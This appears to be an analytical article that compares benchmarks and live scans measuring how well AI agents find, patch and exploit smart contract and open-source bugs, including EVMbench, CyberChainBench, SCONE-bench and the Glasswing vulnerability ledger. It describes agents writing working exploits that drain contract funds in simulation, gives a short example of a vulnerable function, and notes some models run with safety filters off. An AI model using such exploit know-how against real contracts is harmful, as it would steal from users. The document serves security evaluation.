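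Smart contract researchers have similar test material. SCRUBD, a dataset described on the website *Smart Contracts Bug Finding Survey*, contains 746 functions from deployed contracts that human reviewers labeled for reentrancy, 244 as vulnerable and 502 as safe. It also has 242 crafted test cases, including unusual ones. *Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection based on Static Analysis and Multi-Objective Search* (2024) uses 176 handwritten contracts, some of which only appear vulnerable. Researchers can use such sets to measure a false-positive rate on difficult code, then use the formula above to calculate precision for any assumed prevalence.

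### How much of the drop rarity explains

Reentrancy is rarer in Salzano and colleagues' 400 deployed contracts than in SmartBugs Curated, which alone should have lowered GPT-4o's precision. Their percentages for SmartBugs Curated are consistent with GPT-4o finding 29 of 33 labelled lines and raising 110 false alarms in 142 contracts. The middle row below shows the expected result if its recall and number of false alarms per contract had stayed the same on the deployed contracts, which have an estimated 25 labelled lines.

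| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBugs Curated, measured | 21% | 88% | 34% |
| Deployed contracts, expected from rarity alone | 7% | 88% | 12% |
| Deployed contracts, measured | 1% | 4% | 1% |

Rarity therefore accounts for about two thirds of the drop in F1 for reentrancy, but for none of the drop in recall. Recall depends only on the contracts that have the bug, so adding clean contracts can't change it. A surge in false alarms didn't cause the rest of the drop in F1 either, because the rounded percentages imply between about 110 and 200 reports on the deployed contracts, compared with the more than 300 assumed in the middle row.

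The prompt and the matching rule were the same for both sets, so those choices matter only when comparing scores from different papers.

Of the effects described here, only wrong labels could lower measured recall, and there is reason to doubt the reentrancy labels. Outside SmartBugs Curated, Salzano and colleagues' dataset has about 58 reentrancy labels in 2,039 contracts, or one for every 35 contracts. Zheng and colleagues confirmed reentrancy in only one of every 620 contracts that a tool had flagged. Salzano and colleagues favoured contracts that several tools had flagged, which could explain part of the difference. Labels on harmless code could explain the rest, and if most of the reentrancy labels are on harmless code, GPT-4o's recall of 4% is weak evidence.

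There is evidence for the loss of recall beyond those labels. GPT-4o also missed far more pattern bugs in Wei and colleagues' contest code, whose labels came from audit reports, than in their short contracts.

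## AI agents on audit-contest code and on later attacks

Most of the low scores on real code described so far come from 2024 models that answered from the text in a prompt. Agents work in many steps and use tools, so they can look up code that a single prompt leaves out. Researchers have tested agents on projects from audit contests and on contracts that attackers robbed. These tests include no textbook contracts, so they show how well agents do on real code but can't directly measure the gap between the two.

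### EVMbench and its model-based judge

In an audit contest, auditors compete for prize money within a fixed period. OpenAI, the crypto investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released a benchmark called EVMbench in February 2026. Most of it comes from Code4rena, the platform that also supplied Wei and colleagues' contest code. The benchmark launched with 120 bugs from 40 audits, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) says that several of the bugs come from audits of Tempo, a blockchain for payments, rather than from contests.

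The benchmark has three tasks:

- In detection, the agent audits a project and writes a report. Its score is the share of the known bugs that the report contains.
- In patching, it repairs the code. The project's own tests must still pass, and a prepared attack must fail.
- In exploitation, it has to take funds from contracts on a private local blockchain, and a program checks the balances afterwards. This task uses 24 of the bugs.

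For detection, GPT-5 judges whether the agent's report identifies a known bug, given a description of that bug. The agent doesn't need to give an exact line, so this scoring is more forgiving than what Salzano and colleagues used for GPT-4o.

Peng and colleagues tested the judge on findings that GPT-5 had rewritten. The judge accepted all 120 that were still correct and 3 of 120 that were wrong. When the wrong findings included an added claim that they matched, it accepted 4 of 120. Errors this rare would hardly change the scores, although real reports may contain more borderline findings than this test did.

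When EVMbench launched, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection score, 45.6%, and GPT-5.3-Codex had the best exploitation score, 72.2%. EVMbench concluded that finding bugs was the main bottleneck, more than repairing or exploiting them. OpenAI also noticed that agents sometimes stopped after finding one bug instead of auditing the rest of the project.

### Scores from May to November 2026

Detection scores have risen quickly since then. Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, tested agents available in late May on the same 120 bugs. They ran each agent with and without access to 83 "skills", folders of auditing instructions and checklists that the agent can open. The last two columns of the table show the runs without skills.

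| Model | Scaffold | Bugs found, no skills | Bugs found, with skills | Audits in which it opened a skill | Precision | Share of prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 79 (65.8%) | 97 (80.8%) | 40 of 40 | 28.8% | 49.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 62 (51.7%) | 64 (53.3%) | 0 | 20.1% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Antigravity | 47 (39.2%) | 50 (41.7%) | 13 | 27.6% | 18.0% |
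| GLM-5.1 | OpenCode | 36 (30.0%) | 41 (34.2%) | 3 | 12.1% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Codex CLI | 34 (28.3%) | 32 (26.7%) | 0 | 11.7% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenCode | 34 (28.3%) | 31 (25.8%) | 1 | 8.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Code | 32 (26.7%) | 29 (24.2%) | 0 | 10.2% | 21.4% |

In Wei and colleagues' test, GPT-4o found 14% of the contest bugs in broad mode. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 66% on EVMbench, which uses fewer projects and only serious bugs, but the choice of bugs is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

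Three agents never opened a skill, yet their results changed by two or three bugs between the two conditions, which gives a rough idea of how much a score varies by chance. GPT-5.5's gain of 18 bugs is far larger. However, 12 of the 83 skills contain case studies or past incidents, which could include some of the benchmark's own bugs.

Most of the agents' findings did not match a known bug. Without skills, GPT-5.5 reported 274 problems, of which 79 (29%) matched. The true precision is probably higher, because the benchmark does not count real bugs that the human auditors missed.

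The share of prize money an agent earns depends heavily on a few high-paying bugs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Codex CLI earned about as much as Claude Opus 4.8 from roughly half as many bugs.

Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* (November 2026) reports a test of newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on different code. Mansouri works for Dedaub, which sells audits. The firm had agents audit the code from eight of its own past audits without seeing the reports. Six of the projects were in Solidity and together had 22 bugs rated medium, high or critical. The typical agent found 45% of them, up from 23% in a first round in June.

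These newer models scored lower than GPT-5.5 did on EVMbench, probably in part because EVMbench contains only serious bugs, while Dedaub's list includes many of medium severity. Across all eight projects, the agents together found 17 of the 22 critical and high-severity bugs but only 15 of the 39 medium ones. The sample is also small. If the typical agent found 10 of the 22 Solidity bugs, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 24% to 68%.

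In Dedaub's test, an average of 4.5 of each agent's ten most severe findings per audit were in the human report, and another 1.1 were real, serious bugs that the auditors had missed. A benchmark like EVMbench, which credits only matches with the report, would leave out about one in five of these correct findings.

### The effect of the scaffold

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and runs its steps. EVMbench mostly tested each model on the scaffold built by that model's developer, Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex CLI for OpenAI's, so a difference in score could come from the model or the scaffold.

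Peng and colleagues also ran three of the models on OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. The table shows how many of the 120 bugs each agent found. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Developer's scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 35 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, low effort | 33 | 35 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium effort | 26 | 29 |
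| GPT-5.3-Codex, high effort | 27 | 33 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, extra-high effort | 30 | 28 |

OpenCode did better in five of the six comparisons. Most differences are two or three bugs, no more than the chance variation in Gao and colleagues' results. Each figure also comes from a single run. The two differences of six bugs are more convincing. Claude Opus 4.5 did better on OpenCode even though five of its 40 audits there ended without a result, compared with two on Claude Code.

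The choice of model matters more than the choice of scaffold. In Gao and colleagues' table, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found between 32 and 34 bugs on three scaffolds, while GPT-5.5 found 79. Peng and colleagues measured a similar jump on a single scaffold, from 16.7% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A scaffold built for auditing can make a larger difference than a general one. In Dedaub's latest round, the best purpose-built system found 60% of the serious Solidity bugs, while a current model given one short prompt found 45%. The system maps the project, searches for bugs in parallel and tries to prove each one before reporting it. It cost about $756 per 10,000 lines of code, compared with $13 to $22 for the single prompt. Mansouri had re-run the system on only four of the six Solidity audits, so the 60% is less certain than the other figures.

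### Published reports and four disputed labels

The agents had no internet access during EVMbench, but the models may have read the audit reports in training. OpenZeppelin (2026), which sells audits and is developing its own AI security tools, raised this problem in March. Most of the benchmark's audits date from 2024 and 2025. OpenZeppelin lists knowledge cutoffs of May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, so many of the reports were public before the cutoffs. EVMbench's files include a canary string to help developers exclude them from training data, but it was added too late to prevent training on these reports.

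Exposure to a report doesn't guarantee that an agent finds the bug. Three of the hardest projects in Peng and colleagues' tests come from 2024 contests, and agents found only 4% of their bugs on average. None of the 26 agent configurations found either bug in the Sequence project, from an October 2025 contest. That project is newer than the cutoffs OpenZeppelin lists, but the benchmark has too few recent projects to tell whether the date explains the failure.

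To avoid contaminated cases, OpenZeppelin checked the labels in audits from after August 2025. It judged four of the bugs rated high-severity to be invalid because the attack doesn't work:

| Contract | Claimed problem | OpenZeppelin's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Tempo's fee exchange | Reentrancy lets a user withdraw too much. | Every nested call still reduces the user's balance, and the transaction fails if the balance runs out. |
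| Tempo's payment channels | A signed voucher also works on another network. | The signature covers the network's identity. |
| Tempo's payment channels | A subtraction wraps around below zero. | The contract uses Solidity 0.8, which stops the transaction. |
| Tempo's stablecoin exchange | A user can cancel an order twice and get two refunds. | The first cancellation clears the order's owner, so the second one fails. |

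An agent that correctly ignored all four would lose 4 points out of 120, or 3.3%. That could change the order of two agents with similar scores, but it is small compared with GPT-5.5's 18-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 in the two later tests.

OpenZeppelin cites the four labels as an example of uneven quality in public security data and warns against relying on contest findings alone. But all four concern Tempo contracts, so they are weak evidence about the contest labels that make up most of the benchmark. They do weaken the part of EVMbench best protected against memorisation. Paradigm's *Introducing EVMbench* states that some tasks use unreleased contracts, and reports on unreleased code are unlikely to be in a model's training data.

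OpenAI has since changed the total in its announcement from 120 bugs to 117 and the best exploitation score from 72.2% to 71.0%. The announcement gives no reason for either change and doesn't mention OpenZeppelin's review.

### Twenty-two attacks from after the models' release

Peng and colleagues repeated the detection task, then tested agents on attacks that happened after the models came out. Two of the three researchers are at a university, and the third, Yajin Zhou, co-founded the blockchain security firm BlockSec. For the detection task, they tested 26 configurations, covering four model families and three scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.6 again came first, with 47.5%.

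The researchers then collected 22 attacks on live contracts that occurred after mid-February 2026. Every model tested had been released by 19 February, and developers collect training data before release. Each case needed a confirmed financial loss, a single serious logic flaw, available or recoverable source code, and an attack the researchers could reproduce. They ran the detection test on eight configurations, again with GPT-5 as the judge.

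The table's middle column shows the percentage of EVMbench projects in which the agent found at least one bug. The averages were calculated from the published figures.

| Configuration | EVMbench: bugs found | EVMbench: projects with a bug found | New attacks: bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5 | 75 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high effort | 22.5 | 48 | 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2 | 60 | 55.0 |
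| GPT-5.3-Codex, low effort | 27.5 | 58 | 54.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, extra-high effort | 25.0 | 55 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium effort | 21.7 | 50 | 45.5 |
| GLM-5 | 20.8 | 48 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with extra tools | 37.5 | 77 | 30.0 |
| **Average** | **29** | **59** | **50** |

Seven of the eight configurations found a larger share of the bugs in the new attacks than in EVMbench, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found a smaller share. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since each agent had only 20 to 22 graded cases. The 95% confidence interval for the score on the new attacks is 41% to 85% for Opus 4.6 and 12% to 54% for Gemini, and each interval includes the model's EVMbench score. For GPT-5.3-Codex at high effort, the increase is too large to attribute to chance.

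EVMbench has an average of three bugs per project and each new case has one, so the higher scores on the new attacks do not mean that those bugs were easier to find. An agent that found one bug in every project and then stopped would score 33% on EVMbench and 100% on the new attacks. OpenAI observed that agents sometimes stop early.

Counting projects instead of bugs removes that disadvantage, and by that count the average falls from 59% to 50%. But this measure favours EVMbench, where an agent has several chances per project. A fair comparison would lie somewhere between the two, so these results don't show whether detection was better or worse on the new attacks.

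The targets also differ in that the contest code was not yet in use, while attackers had already exploited every bug in the newer set. Such bugs may be easier than average, or the contracts may have had less review. Requiring a single, reproducible flaw could also have excluded complicated cases.

Even so, the results rule out a simple memorisation account. Agents that mainly recalled published findings should have found almost nothing in attacks that nobody had yet described, but Opus 4.6 found 13 of 20. Memorisation may still have raised some EVMbench scores. Gemini's drop from 77% of projects to 30% of cases would fit that, although Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of it. Also, although the attacks were new, some of the contracts could be older than the models, or copies of contracts with a known bug.

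Six of the 22 bugs were easy for nearly every agent. They were clear faults within a single function, such as an unchecked multiplication. All eight agents missed four of the others, and five more were each found by only one agent. These harder bugs mostly involved several contracts or wrong assumptions about an outside service, as in the earlier lending example.

### 541 past attacks, split by date

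*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, built from 541 attacks between 2020 and 2026. An agent gets a contract's address and a point in the blockchain's history just before the attack, and can read the contract's code and the blockchain's state at that point. For 21% of the contracts, no source code is public, so the agent has to work from decompiled bytecode.

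In the detection task, the agent gets one answer and must correctly name both the vulnerable function and the type of bug, which is one of five: price manipulation, accounting error, access control, reentrancy or missing input validation. The exploitation task uses 200 of the attacks, and the score is the agent's profit as a percentage of the original attacker's, capped at 100%. A patch counts only if it blocks the original attack and leaves past legitimate transactions working.

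| Model | Detection | Exploitation | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37.5 | 43.7 | 23.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.2 | 20.2 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.8 | 42.3 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.5 | 43.3 | 19.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.9 | 37.4 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.6 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 16.8 | 24.9 | 3.2 |

The detection scores are lower than those of Peng and colleagues partly because the scoring is stricter. In their test, an agent could list many possible bugs, and the judge looked for the right one. Here GPT-5.5 named the right function in 50.8% of cases and the right type in 56.4%, but both in only 37.5%. The most common mistake was labeling an accounting error as price manipulation. The two overlap when faulty arithmetic affects a price, so some of these answers probably described the bug well enough for an auditor.

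Huang and colleagues also compared attacks from before 2025 with later ones:

| Test | Before 2025 | 2025 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, detection | 36.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detection | 39.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, exploitation | 44.9% | 38.8% |

Opus 4.7 detected 165 of 455 older attacks and 18 of 86 newer ones. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 times. This comparison tests the effect of time better than the one between EVMbench and the 22 new attacks, because the older and newer cases have the same format and scoring.

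The drop is consistent with models benefiting from published explanations of older attacks. Newer attacks may also be harder, because developers have learned to avoid simpler mistakes. The comparison does not adjust for the difficulty or type of the bugs. If published explanations are the whole cause, they raise Opus 4.7's score on the older attacks by about 15 points. That is substantial, but much smaller than the 44-point drop in GPT-4o's recall between textbook and deployed contracts.

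The dividing date may also be too early. Huang and colleagues treat every attack from 2025 onwards as later than all the models' knowledge cutoffs, but OpenZeppelin lists cutoffs of May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, two of the models in this test. The later group may therefore include attacks covered in some models' training data, which would make the effect of exposure look smaller than it is.

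The exploitation score fell by only 6 points. Judging from the averages, about 85 of the 200 exploitation cases are from 2025 or later, and with samples that small, a 6-point difference could easily be chance. Remembering an explanation would also have helped the agents less in the exploitation task, because they are given the type of bug and the function. They could still have remembered the attack itself, since working reproductions of all 541 attacks are public on GitHub. But if remembering attacks had been the main reason for their success, the score should have fallen much further on the newer cases.

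### Why one test found no successful exploits

Peng and colleagues also tested five agents on exploiting their 22 new attacks, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit. With 0 successes out of 22, any one agent's true success rate could still be as high as about 13%, which is well below most of the exploitation scores in CyberChainBench. The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026) reported the result with comments from Zhou but none from OpenAI or Paradigm.

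The two tests differ in several ways:

| | Peng and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 22, all after mid-February 2026 | 200, more than half before 2025 |
| Information about the bug | None | Its type and function |
| Feedback | The agent runs its own tests on a copy of the blockchain. | A tool runs each attempt and calculates the profit. |
| Time limit | 6 hours | 30 minutes |
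| Scoring | Success requires a net profit. | The score is the share of the original profit. |
| Model access | OpenRouter, a commercial service | Trusted-access programs, with safety filters off where possible |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 20.2% |

Newer models can't be the main explanation for the gap, because Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were evaluated in both tests. The time limit can't be either, because it was 12 times longer in the test where every attempt failed. Partial credit doesn't explain the gap, since Peng and colleagues would have counted even a small net profit as a success. Exposure to old attacks probably plays a limited role, because Opus 4.7 still scored 38.8% on attacks from 2025 or later.

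The information about the bug is a more plausible cause, but probably not the only one. In the detection test, Opus 4.6 identified 13 of the bugs in the same set of attacks, so it could often have worked out what the other benchmark's agents were told. In an EVMbench experiment that Peng and colleagues cite, telling GPT-5.2 which mechanism was broken raised its exploitation score from 62.5% to 76.4%, a much smaller gain than the one from 0% to 37%.

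Feedback may have mattered more. In Huang and colleagues' tests, agents often made no profit for many steps, then reached nearly the full amount soon after a first small success. Their tool tells an agent immediately about such a success. Peng and colleagues' agents spent most of their time reading code and querying the blockchain, and often gave up after several failed transactions.

Safety filters could also have contributed, since a model that refuses to help with an attack would fail even if it could carry it out. However, Peng and colleagues don't list refusals among the common failures.

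Every agent scored zero on every case, even though nearly all of them had recognised six of the bugs, so something in the setup may also have prevented them from succeeding. Peng and colleagues selected only attacks that could be reproduced in isolation, which makes this less likely. Running the original attacks with the agents' tools and time limits would settle the question.

The zero on the 22 cases is best read as a result for agents working without the bug's location and a profit check, until someone repeats the cases with that help. The result still counts against EVMbench's conclusion that finding the bug is the main bottleneck. CyberChainBench does too, because even when its agents knew which function was vulnerable, the best of them recovered less than half of the original attackers' profit on average.

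## What models find when they scan live code

If nobody has reported a bug, a model has no label to memorise, so finding the bug is strong evidence that the model can analyse real code. Models have found such bugs in smart contracts and many other programs, but a list of finds doesn't show how many bugs they missed.

### SCONE-bench and attacks after the cutoff

One well-documented scan of live contracts grew out of SCONE-bench, a benchmark that Xiao, Killian and colleagues published in December 2025 as part of two research programmes linked to Anthropic. It contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent gets a contract's source code and a local copy of the blockchain, but no description of the bug. It has 60 minutes to find a flaw and write a script that exploits it. It succeeds if its balance grows by at least 0.1 ether, or 0.1 BNB on Binance's blockchain.

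Ten models, with eight attempts at each contract, together exploited 207 of the 405 (51%). To limit the effect of memorisation, the researchers also counted only contracts attacked after the models' knowledge cutoffs, which they set at June 1, 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and March 1, 2025 for the others. Three models together exploited 19 of the 34 later contracts (56%), and Opus 4.5 alone exploited 13 of the 20 attacked after its cutoff (65%).

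The success rate was slightly higher on the later contracts, although only three models contributed to that figure instead of ten. If the models had mostly recalled published attacks, the rate should have been much lower on those contracts.

In SCONE-bench, Opus 4.5 made a profit on most of the later contracts without knowing the type or location of the bug. A lack of that information therefore can't by itself explain why Peng and colleagues' newer agents never made a profit in 110 attempts. Having eight attempts instead of one probably helped Opus 4.5.

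The success rate is more informative than the $4.6 million in simulated theft, because two contracts account for 92% of the money. The benchmark has also become too easy for the strongest models. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, exploited every vulnerability tested, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Most of those attacks had been public for more than a year by then.

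### Two unknown flaws in 2,849 contracts

Xiao, Killian and colleagues then ran agents on contracts with no known vulnerabilities. They started with every contract deployed on Binance Smart Chain between April 1 and October 1, 2025, and applied four filters:

| Filter | Contracts left |
|---|---|
| None | 9,437,874 |
| Follows the ERC20 token standard | 73,542 |
| Traded at least once in September | 39,000 |
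| Has public source code | 23,500 |
| Has at least $1,000 available for trading | 2,849 |

On October 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each made one attempt at every remaining contract, in simulation. Both found the same two flaws and wrote working exploits for them, worth $3,694 in total.

The first flaw was in a function that should only have estimated a token holder's reward. This invented example shows the same kind of mistake:

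```solidity
function estimateReward(uint amount) public returns (uint) {
    uint reward = amount * rewardRate / 100;
    // bug: an estimate should not change any balance
    balances[msg.sender] += reward;
    return reward;
}
```

The developers left out the keyword `view`, which marks a function as read-only, so anyone could call this function repeatedly and receive new tokens each time. The agents inflated their balance this way and sold the tokens for about $2,500.

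The second flaw was in a service for launching tokens, which collects trading fees for a beneficiary chosen by the token's creator. If the creator chose nobody, any caller could name an address and withdraw the fees.

Later events confirmed both flaws. An independent security researcher rescued the money that the first flaw put at risk. An attacker exploited the second four days after the agents found it and took about $1,000. The models could not have memorised labels for these bugs, although they may have recognised patterns from similar contracts, which would also help in practice.

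The researchers published enough detail to calculate the yield and cost of GPT-5's scan:

| Measure | GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Contracts exploited | 2 of 2,849, or one in about 1,425 |
| Total cost | $3,476 |
| Cost per contract scanned | $1.22 |
| Cost per vulnerable contract found | $1,738 |
| Average simulated revenue per exploit | $1,847 |
| Average profit per exploit | $109 |

These averages are very uncertain because they are based on only two finds. The 95% confidence interval for the yield runs from about one in 12,000 to one in 400, or between $480 and $14,000 per vulnerable contract. This cost covers only model use, not the researchers' time. A better filter would lower it, since most of the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing.

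The low yield could mean that the agents missed most of the bugs or that the sample had few to find. GPT-5 found two exploitable contracts, so the sample had about four if the model catches half of them, and about 40 if it catches one in 20.

Comparing the two agents' findings doesn't settle how many bugs remain. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two searches by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number of animals found both times. Both agents found the same two bugs, so this method gives a total of 2 × 2 / 2 = 2, which would mean no bugs were left. But the method assumes the searches are independent, and two language models probably overlook many of the same difficult bugs.

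### Finds in audits and bug bounties

Other researchers have reported previously unknown bugs in contracts. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reports that a system called PropertyGPT found 12. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) describes an auditing agent called Heimdallr. The paper also analyses previously unknown, confirmed bugs in real contracts and tests whether the agent can reproduce recent high-value attacks.

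An AI agent also found a serious bug in the software that runs the XRP Ledger, which is a blockchain rather than a smart contract. *XRPL patched bug that could have minted 18 trillion XRP* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the bug, an overflow, was about ten years old and could have created 18 trillion XRP in one transaction. That is about 180 times the intended supply. Ripple, the company most closely associated with XRP, paid a $250,000 reward, according to *ZachXBT Criticizes Ripple’s $250,000 Bounty for the XRP Ledger Bug* (Daodu, 2026).

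An overflow is one of the simplest bugs on the DASP list, yet this one remained for a decade in software that protects a great deal of money. The reward shows how much Ripple valued the discovery, but not how much the search cost or how many other searches found nothing.

Successful reports like these reach the news, but most rejected ones don't. CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026) says that HackerOne had a record third quarter, up 22% on the second, and that HackenProof now sorts 70% of its submissions without a human. Estimating precision would require knowing how many AI-written reports such platforms reject.

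### Project Glasswing's public ledger

Much larger counts exist for ordinary software. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave companies and open-source developers access to Mythos Preview to secure their code. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and tracks the results in a public ledger. Each entry begins as a hash, a short fingerprint of the bug's details. Anthropic can keep the details secret until developers have had time to fix the bug, and outsiders can then check them against the hash.

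Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2, covering Mythos Preview and other Claude models:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged to be real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
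| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic has sent 5,087 reports to the people who maintain 680 open-source projects, an average of 7.5 per project, and they have patched an average of 0.9 bugs per project. These averages exclude projects that received no reports. Anthropic had already scanned more than 1,000 projects by May, so the averages per scanned project are lower.

The ledger doesn't include spending, so its totals can't be used to calculate a cost per bug. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in model usage credits, but part of that paid for companies to scan their own software, and the ledger doesn't include those results.

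The security firm VulnCheck reads the ledger much more critically. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports VulnCheck's breakdown of the 7,349 entries: 217 bugs are marked as fixed, Anthropic has reported another 4,866 to maintainers, 193 await reporting, 1,654 are duplicates and 419 are withdrawn.

Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every reported bug for which maintainers have since released a fix, while VulnCheck's 217 includes only entries with the status "fixed" (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*).

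The choice of denominator affects the fix rate even more. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates and gets 0.6%. That total includes candidates that nobody has reported to maintainers, who therefore can't fix them. Maintainers have patched 12% of the 5,087 reported bugs.

That share has risen since May, when Openwall (2026) recorded 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6%. The current share also understates how many reports are correct, because patches take time and 4,613 of the ledger's entries are less than two months old.

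Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the raw counts include some bugs more than once. VulnCheck also treats the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the bugs first, but they don't show that.

Both companies have an interest in the outcome, because Anthropic sells the models and VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Cornelißen runs a smaller AI scanning project that has reported 120 bugs in 15 open-source projects, about the same number per project as Glasswing. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the bugs Cornelißen's project reported. Cornelißen attributes this to checking every finding before reporting it and including proof, so the share of bugs fixed depends on the reporting process as well as the model.

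### How many of the reports are right?

Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2% is the precision on the findings that outside firms reviewed (6,009 of 6,376). These are 17% of all candidates, and Anthropic gives priority to those that seem most serious. Overall precision could be anywhere from 16%, if every unreviewed candidate is wrong, to 99%, if every one is right. Reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen candidates would narrow this range considerably.

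The 94.2% also includes bugs that maintainers already knew about and real bugs that they are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the code. It is therefore a more lenient measure than the share of reports that were new and useful.

Checking can greatly reduce the number of reported vulnerabilities, as it did for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. VulnCheck notes that in May, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, checked five findings that Mythos Preview had reported as vulnerabilities and confirmed one. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg later received reports through OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that sends findings to projects without human review. Of 34 published reports, the project rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. Precision on these reports is therefore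 between 18% and 44%, depending on how many of the last nine are confirmed.

Curl is a hard case because its developers had already used several AI scanners. Few easy bugs remained, which by itself lowers precision. Results elsewhere are better. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports a "false positive rate" of about 30% when Palo Alto Networks ran Mythos Preview and two other models on its own products. If that means the share of reports that were wrong, precision was about 70%, and it improved once the company gave the models more information about its systems.

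Severity ratings also drop when maintainers review the findings. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Human review is now the main limit on the process. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October, people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. OSS Scanner gets reports to developers sooner, but the developers have to check them.

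### A better model or a larger search

An increase in the number of bugs found doesn't necessarily mean that models have become better at finding them. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI examined this for Mythos Preview by counting the publicly recorded vulnerabilities rated high or critical at 21 organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

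Mythos Preview became available in April along with a large budget for using it, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs with the same money. Epoch AI cites the security company AISLE, which reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the bugs Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a bug in a chosen piece of code is easier than finding it in a whole project, so AISLE's result doesn't show that the small models would have found these bugs.

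The evidence on exploitation is clearer. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can exploit a flaw, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding bugs, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages in that area were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity.

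Glasswing's results may not fully apply to smart contracts. Most of the vulnerabilities published so far are memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer. An agent can often confirm such an error by making the program crash, but many business-logic bugs have no symptom that obvious.

### What a developer can learn from each

A benchmark and a live scan answer different questions for a developer who is about to deploy a contract:

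| Question | Benchmark | Live scan |
|---|---|---|
| What share of bugs does the model find? | It gives an estimate for the kinds of bug in the test. | The total number of bugs is unknown. |
| Can the model find bugs without recalling answers? | Only cases from after the cutoff provide good evidence. | A confirmed unknown bug is direct evidence. |
| What share of its reports are wrong? | This requires clean code or a check of every report. | This requires a record of every rejected report. |
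| What does a confirmed bug cost in ordinary code? | The items were chosen because they have bugs, so the cost is too low. | Total cost divided by confirmed bugs gives an estimate. |

A developer needs recall most when the agent reports nothing. Suppose the chance that a contract has an exploitable bug is p before the scan, the agent's recall is r, and it raises no false alarms because it tests every exploit. The chance that a bug remains after a scan with no finds is:

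p × (1 − r) / (1 − p × r)

If p is 30% and r is 65%, the risk falls to 13%. If r is only 20%, it falls to 26%, so the developer has learned very little from the scan. The 65% is Opus 4.5's score on the later SCONE-bench attacks, all of which used bugs that a human attacker had already exploited. The agent's recall on the developer's contract could be quite different, and it can't be estimated from the two finds among 2,849 live contracts.

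A positive result is much easier to use. If the agent produces a working exploit, the developer can run it on a local copy of the blockchain and see the money leave the contract. That is reason enough to delay the launch, even if the agent has low recall or precision on other code.
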